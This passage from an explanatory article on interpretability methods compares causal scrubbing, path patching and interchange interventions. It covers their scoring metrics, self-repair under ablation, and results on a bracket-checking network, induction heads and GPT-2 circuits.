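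On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, because those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. When the researchers trained DAS on models with easily detectable pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied on them. In those cases, a high interchange intervention accuracy was no evidence about the model's own mechanism.

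The problem was much smaller in unmodified models. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside that range. When the intervention swapped the whole activation at a site, none did in any model or task.

The exception was a DAS variant that could not use the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity. The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. Mixing inputs can easily create such combinations.

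### Whether mixtures change the conclusions

Single-node swaps missed the error in the five-node hypothesis, and they can also miss an interaction between two nodes. Suppose node A has value a, usually 1, and a later node B has value b, normally 2a. Suppose also that the output includes the term (a − 1)(b − 2a). This term is zero if the researcher replaces only A, because B adjusts to 2a, and zero if the researcher replaces only B, because a stays at 1. If the researcher replaces both, setting a = 3 and b = 2, the term is −8.

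Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, looked for terms of this form in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, the term's mean square was more than ten times larger when they replaced both sites than when they replaced one. This comparison measures how visible such a mechanism would be if the network had it, but doesn't show that the network has it.

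They therefore also tested a known connection in GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence, in which one attention head influences a later head that copies the name to the output. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts found small changes too. For this pair, conclusions from single swaps also hold for mixtures, although the researchers regard the result as exploratory.

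Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found large interactions between individual heads and the rest of the network on the same task. They measured each head's effect by both noising and denoising, and the interaction is the difference between the two results. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, and is zero if later layers simply add the head's contribution to that of the rest of the network.

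When the prompts differed in a single word, such as a singular noun made plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell to about 0.51 with less similar prompts, and was as low as 0.10 in larger GPT-2 models. The choice of source input can therefore change which heads seem to matter most. In 99 of 129 networks compiled from hand-written programs, however, every interaction was practically zero, so a test that works well on such networks may do worse on a trained one.

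Replacing the activations of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from another prompt lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The drop was larger in the second case because the remaining heads, still responding to the original prompt, pushed the model towards the wrong name. Those same heads helped when the circuit was intact. The circuit's measured contribution therefore depends on what the other heads are doing, and neither measurement is simply an error.

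### When ablation looks like self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often seem to compensate, an effect called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect to find backups by removing a circuit and looking for components that become important only afterwards. It concludes that an explanation of a model with such backups should describe both how the intact circuit works and how responsibility shifts when the circuit breaks.

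Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is usually there before the ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer, and the researchers moved an important neuron gradually from its value on one to its value on the other. They express its position as a dose λ, which is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. The contribution of a later component r then roughly follows a straight line:

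E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2, the component contributes −1 in an ordinary run, so it works against the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. Its rule is the same in both cases, even though it seems to have switched on in response to the damage. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the recipient-naming circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

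An ablation also doesn't control how far the activation moves. If a neuron is 5 on one statement and 6 on its partner, setting it to zero on the first gives λ = 11, far outside the range from −1 to 1 where the straight-line relationship holds. Resampling uses a natural activation, but a donor value of 8 would still give λ = −5. Apparent repair can therefore vary with the replacement value even though the network is the same. The evidence for the straight-line relationship comes mostly from one task at one position in the text, so the relationship may not explain every case of self-repair.

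If Ahmad and colleagues are right about a component, leaving it out of a hypothesis is an error even for someone who cares only about real inputs, because the component already opposes the answer on those inputs. A backup that has little effect until other components fail is closer to the duplicated circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one such head, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the heads it backs up. A hypothesis that omits this head could describe ordinary runs well and still fail when a test replaces the main heads.

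## What the tests have found in trained networks

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers in 2022. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to a model with the same design as one of those transformers. Both groups scored their hypotheses as percentages, but the percentages measure different things.

### Two ways to score a hypothesis

Redwood Research reports the percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are, so lower is better. Let L_orig be the model's ordinary loss, L_scrub its loss after scrubbing, and L_base its loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing. Then

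loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrub − L_orig) / (L_base − L_orig)

For the bracket checker, L_base is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The ordinary loss is 0.0003 and the shuffled loss is 4.30, so a scrubbed loss of 0.30 gives a score of 93%. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Redwood describes it as an aid for comparing losses and says it means little as a fraction.

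In path patching, the proportion explained compares the average unexplained effect with the average total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging, so increases and decreases can't cancel. Suppose testing a hypothesis raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.5 on another, while replacing every relevant path raises it by 2 on the first and leaves the second unchanged. The loss recovered is 100%, but the proportion explained is 50%.

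Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. In its induction experiments, Redwood kept the labels in place and set the zero point by running only the induction heads on another text, so a score of 80% in those experiments doesn't mean the same as 80% on the bracket checker.

### A network that checks brackets

The bracket checker has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 brackets and correctly classifies 99.99% of the random sequences in the test. A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

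The researchers had already worked out by hand how the network seemed to apply these rules. They turned their account into three claims, writing 2.1 for head 1 in layer 2, with both numbers counted from zero:

1. Only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the first bracket is open and that the counts are equal. Head 2.1 checks the running count from the right.
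2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on what reaches them at the first bracket's position, which is the bracket itself and the share of open brackets computed by head 0.0.
3. Head 2.1 combines separate results from every position, each showing whether the running count fails there.

Redwood Research obtained these scores:

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
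| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The scores fall because more specific claims permit more replacements, and each extra replacement can bring misleading evidence into head 2.1. Under claim 1, all of head 2.1's input comes from a single sequence. Claim 3 lets each of the 42 positions in that input (a start marker, up to 40 brackets and an end marker) come from a different sequence. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs: 4 for head 1.0, 4 for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and 1 for everything else that reaches the output.

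The claims also interact. Adding claim 2 to claim 1 costs 5 points and adding claim 3 costs 9, but adding both costs 21.

Some mistakes lower the score surprisingly little. When the researchers left out the check on the first bracket and had heads 1.0 and 2.0 test only for equal counts, claim 1 still recovered 88%. They would have had trouble spotting the omission from that score alone, because the two versions of the check usually agree on this data. Replacing head 0.0's contribution under claim 2 with its value on a random input lowered the score only from 88% to 84%.

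Comparing versions of the claims was more informative. The early version of claim 3 that recovered 77% assumed that head 0.0 attends only to brackets from its own position rightwards, but the head also gives some attention to brackets on the left. Using a weighted average of the share of open brackets on each side raised the score to 84%.

### Induction heads under causal scrubbing

Induction heads help a language model continue a repeated phrase. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", the model can predict "ley" by finding what followed "urs" the first time. An attention head does this by comparing a query, which represents what to look for from the current position, with keys, which represent what can be matched at each earlier position. It then copies information, called the value, from the positions that match.

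In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks "ley" as coming after "urs". An induction head in the second layer matches the current "urs" to that mark and copies "ley". The induction head's queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys should depend only on the previous-token head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. The ordinary loss was 0.160, and running the two induction heads on another text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase. Each row revises the hypothesis in the row above.

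| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of all first-layer heads to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave the previous-token head and the "self-attending" heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Model the self-attending heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
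| Also distinguish typical from atypical behaviour of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The biggest gain came from paths through the other first-layer heads. Many of these heads attend partly to their own position, which adds a predictably transformed copy of the token to the second layer's input. The induction heads had evidently learned to use both the copy and the original.

Letting the queries and keys use three tokens added another 14 points. This is consistent with a head that responds more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example.

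The self-attending heads caused a subtler problem. They attend to earlier copies of the current token, whose positions vary between texts. Taking their attention pattern from another text makes them attend to the wrong positions, even though every copy would have given them the same information. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then specified little about what they do.

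To test a more specific claim, the researchers predicted each self-attending head's output as if it attended only to the current token, and took the residual from another text. They also restored the earlier restrictions on the previous-token head. The score was 86%. The hypothesis in the last row adds a rule for cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after quotation marks or the word "a".

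Specialists already suspected that the standard account was incomplete. Some people who had written an earlier paper on induction heads guessed the first experiment's score roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

### The same account under path patching

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a model with the same design and identified a previous-token head and two induction heads with the same numbers. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts and scored its predictions at every token, whether or not induction was likely to help. As before, the zero point was the result of taking all paths through the induction heads from another text, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

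The initial hypotheses, called Direct-V, Direct-Q and PTH-K, correspond to the standard account's claims about values, queries and keys. The "positional" versions add paths from a relevant token through any of the eight first-layer heads.

| Version | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Positional | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

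The combined score alone would not have shown the researchers where their account was incomplete. Testing the three inputs separately showed that the added paths greatly improved the account of values and queries but barely helped with keys. The positional version had also stopped the keys from using anything earlier than the previous token, so earlier tokens probably mattered too. Giving queries and keys a window of three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%.

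To find the rest, the researchers looked at individual predictions. In an article about a jazz musician, the patched model had higher loss on names that had appeared before, even where simple induction would not have predicted them. The researchers proposed that, besides induction, head 1.5 performs what they call parroting, which raises the probability of any earlier token of a kind that tends to recur.

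Results on narrower sets of text supported this. The three-token hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained where induction was useful, but about 54% where copying any earlier token (parroting) was useful. Parroting requires head 1.5's keys to carry the identity of the token at each earlier position, so the researchers added those paths to the hypothesis. This brought the score to 73.5%.

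Causal scrubbing and path patching therefore found many of the same missing routes. The standard claim about keys scored 79% in Redwood's experiment and 53.3% in the path patching experiment. Redwood's version of the claim was stricter, because the previous-token head could use only the previous token and its attention pattern came from another text. A stricter claim would normally score lower, so the gap probably comes from the scoring formula and the choice of text.

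The gap can't come from how the two tests draw inputs. In its induction experiments, Redwood used one other text for everything it replaced, which makes causal scrubbing almost the same procedure as path patching. Of the two studies, only Redwood's last refinement tested whether inputs with the same value in H are interchangeable.

### Which heads carry a number in GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. To find which attention heads carry the value of N, the researchers picked one head at a time and ran all paths through it on a prompt with a different number. For comparison, they ran each head on a version of the prompt corrupted with random noise.

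The choice of replacement changed which heads seemed to matter. GPT-2 small normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Taking either head's activation from a prompt with a different number left the rate at about 88%. The researchers suggest that these heads help the model recognise that a number is present, but not which one.

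They then built a hypothesis by adding heads in order of their individual effects. Two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 72.8%, and eight recovered 98.0%. These scores are much higher than the first ones for induction, but the hypothesis is much weaker because it lists which heads carry the number without specifying what they compute or which routes between them matter.

### The dispute over what the scores mean

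A few months after Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, Shlegeris commented on the main post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the method's scores, which he now found confusing. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the team's scores were often far lower. He thought explanations with these lower scores might be good enough for practical use, or too incomplete to be useful.

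The bracket checker shows that the percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. About 26% of its sequences are balanced, so a model that ignored the input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% recovered on Redwood's scale. The full hypothesis recovered 72%, which is a loss of about 1.2, so the scrubbed network had a higher loss than a model that ignored the input.

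Redwood deliberately chose a baseline worse than an uninformed guess because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and shuffled answers keep the model's usual confidence. A very confident model incurs a large loss for each error, so its scrubbed answers could still contain useful information that recalibration would reveal. This reasonably justifies the experiment, but the 72% figure still can't mean that the hypothesis is 72% correct.

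Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing two mechanisms that give the same answer. Researchers could still search for explanations with high scrubbing scores, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them by how useful they are.

In a later review, he still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one, but said the work's main contribution was its negative results. The experiments had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people claimed, and the team had obtained only "mediocre results" on GPT-2's recipient-naming circuit. The team abandoned interpretability a few months later, partly because of these findings. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, so measures of faithfulness seemed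 unimportant to him.

One commenter agreed about the metric but objected that other researchers had used and extended the work. Another asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism also covered circuits without labels, which identify the parts of a network that do a task without explaining what each part computes. The answer was that he probably meant explanations that people can fully understand. Automated tools such as ACDC find unlabeled circuits by testing connections one at a time and discarding those with little effect. An ACDC author wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired the tool. An earlier commenter had worried that causal scrubbing sets the bar for a circuit too high.

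The results on small models support Shlegeris's view that the explanations were incomplete more clearly than they support his doubts about their usefulness. In both induction studies, a low score led researchers to paths they could identify and test. But part of the improvement in score came from making weaker claims. Redwood, for example, gained 15 points by leaving several heads intact.

### Recent uses

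The 2022 and 2023 experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use both approaches. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check a circuit. They say a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the behaviour, but complain that studies use incompatible metrics.

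The result of an interchange experiment can depend heavily on which part of a hypothesis one tests. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports such experiments on the recipient-naming task in GPT-2. In the accepted account, "subject inhibition" heads steer later "name mover" heads away from the giver's name, and the name movers copy the recipient's name to the output. In the unmodified model, swapping the name movers' outputs gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the subject inhibition heads' outputs did so only 64.5% of the time. The second figure rose to 93.0% after extra training designed to concentrate the behaviour in a smaller circuit.

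A hypothesis can also work well on some inputs and badly on others, which an average doesn't show. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests whether a language model retrieves an item by its group's position in the prompt. The researchers swapped activations between pairs of 512 prompts that the model answered correctly, and linked two prompts whenever the swaps worked perfectly. The linked groups consisted mainly of prompts that asked about items near the start or end, so the hypothesis seems to hold there but not in the middle. Geiger and colleagues had used a similar graph of linked examples in 2021 to find sets on which a hypothesis held completely.

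Researchers rarely run every possible swap, so they also need to know how far a sampled score may be from the true one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculates this margin for interchange intervention accuracy. If each swap scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number n needed for a margin of error ε with an error probability of at most δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

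With 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. The bound applies when the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin or a method that allows repeated checking.

Asiaee compared two such methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version with half the units in one layer removed. The method that ignores how much the scores vary needed 1,141 swaps to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, while the one that adapts to the variation needed 64. The adaptive method needed 131 when it concentrated on swaps thought likely to have large effects and weighted the results to correct for this. That strategy was better for finding failures than for confirming a high score.

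The number of units swapped in each intervention made a larger difference. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. More sampling would make either figure more precise but wouldn't settle which one better describes the simplified network. The same statistics could apply to causal scrubbing, although their simplest versions would need a cap on the loss, which has no upper limit.

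No published experiment appears to run both full causal scrubbing and interchange interventions on the same hypothesis about the same trained network. Separate studies have tried the two approaches on GPT-2's recipient-naming circuit, but with different scores.

Kale and colleagues come closest to comparing the two tests directly. They compared three kinds of intervention on one task, in which models look up where a ball is. The scrubbing test pointed to the name in all three models, as did their swap test. But they resampled only a single state and did not work backwards through the network, so their results don't show how often the two tests would give different results for a hypothesis with many parts.
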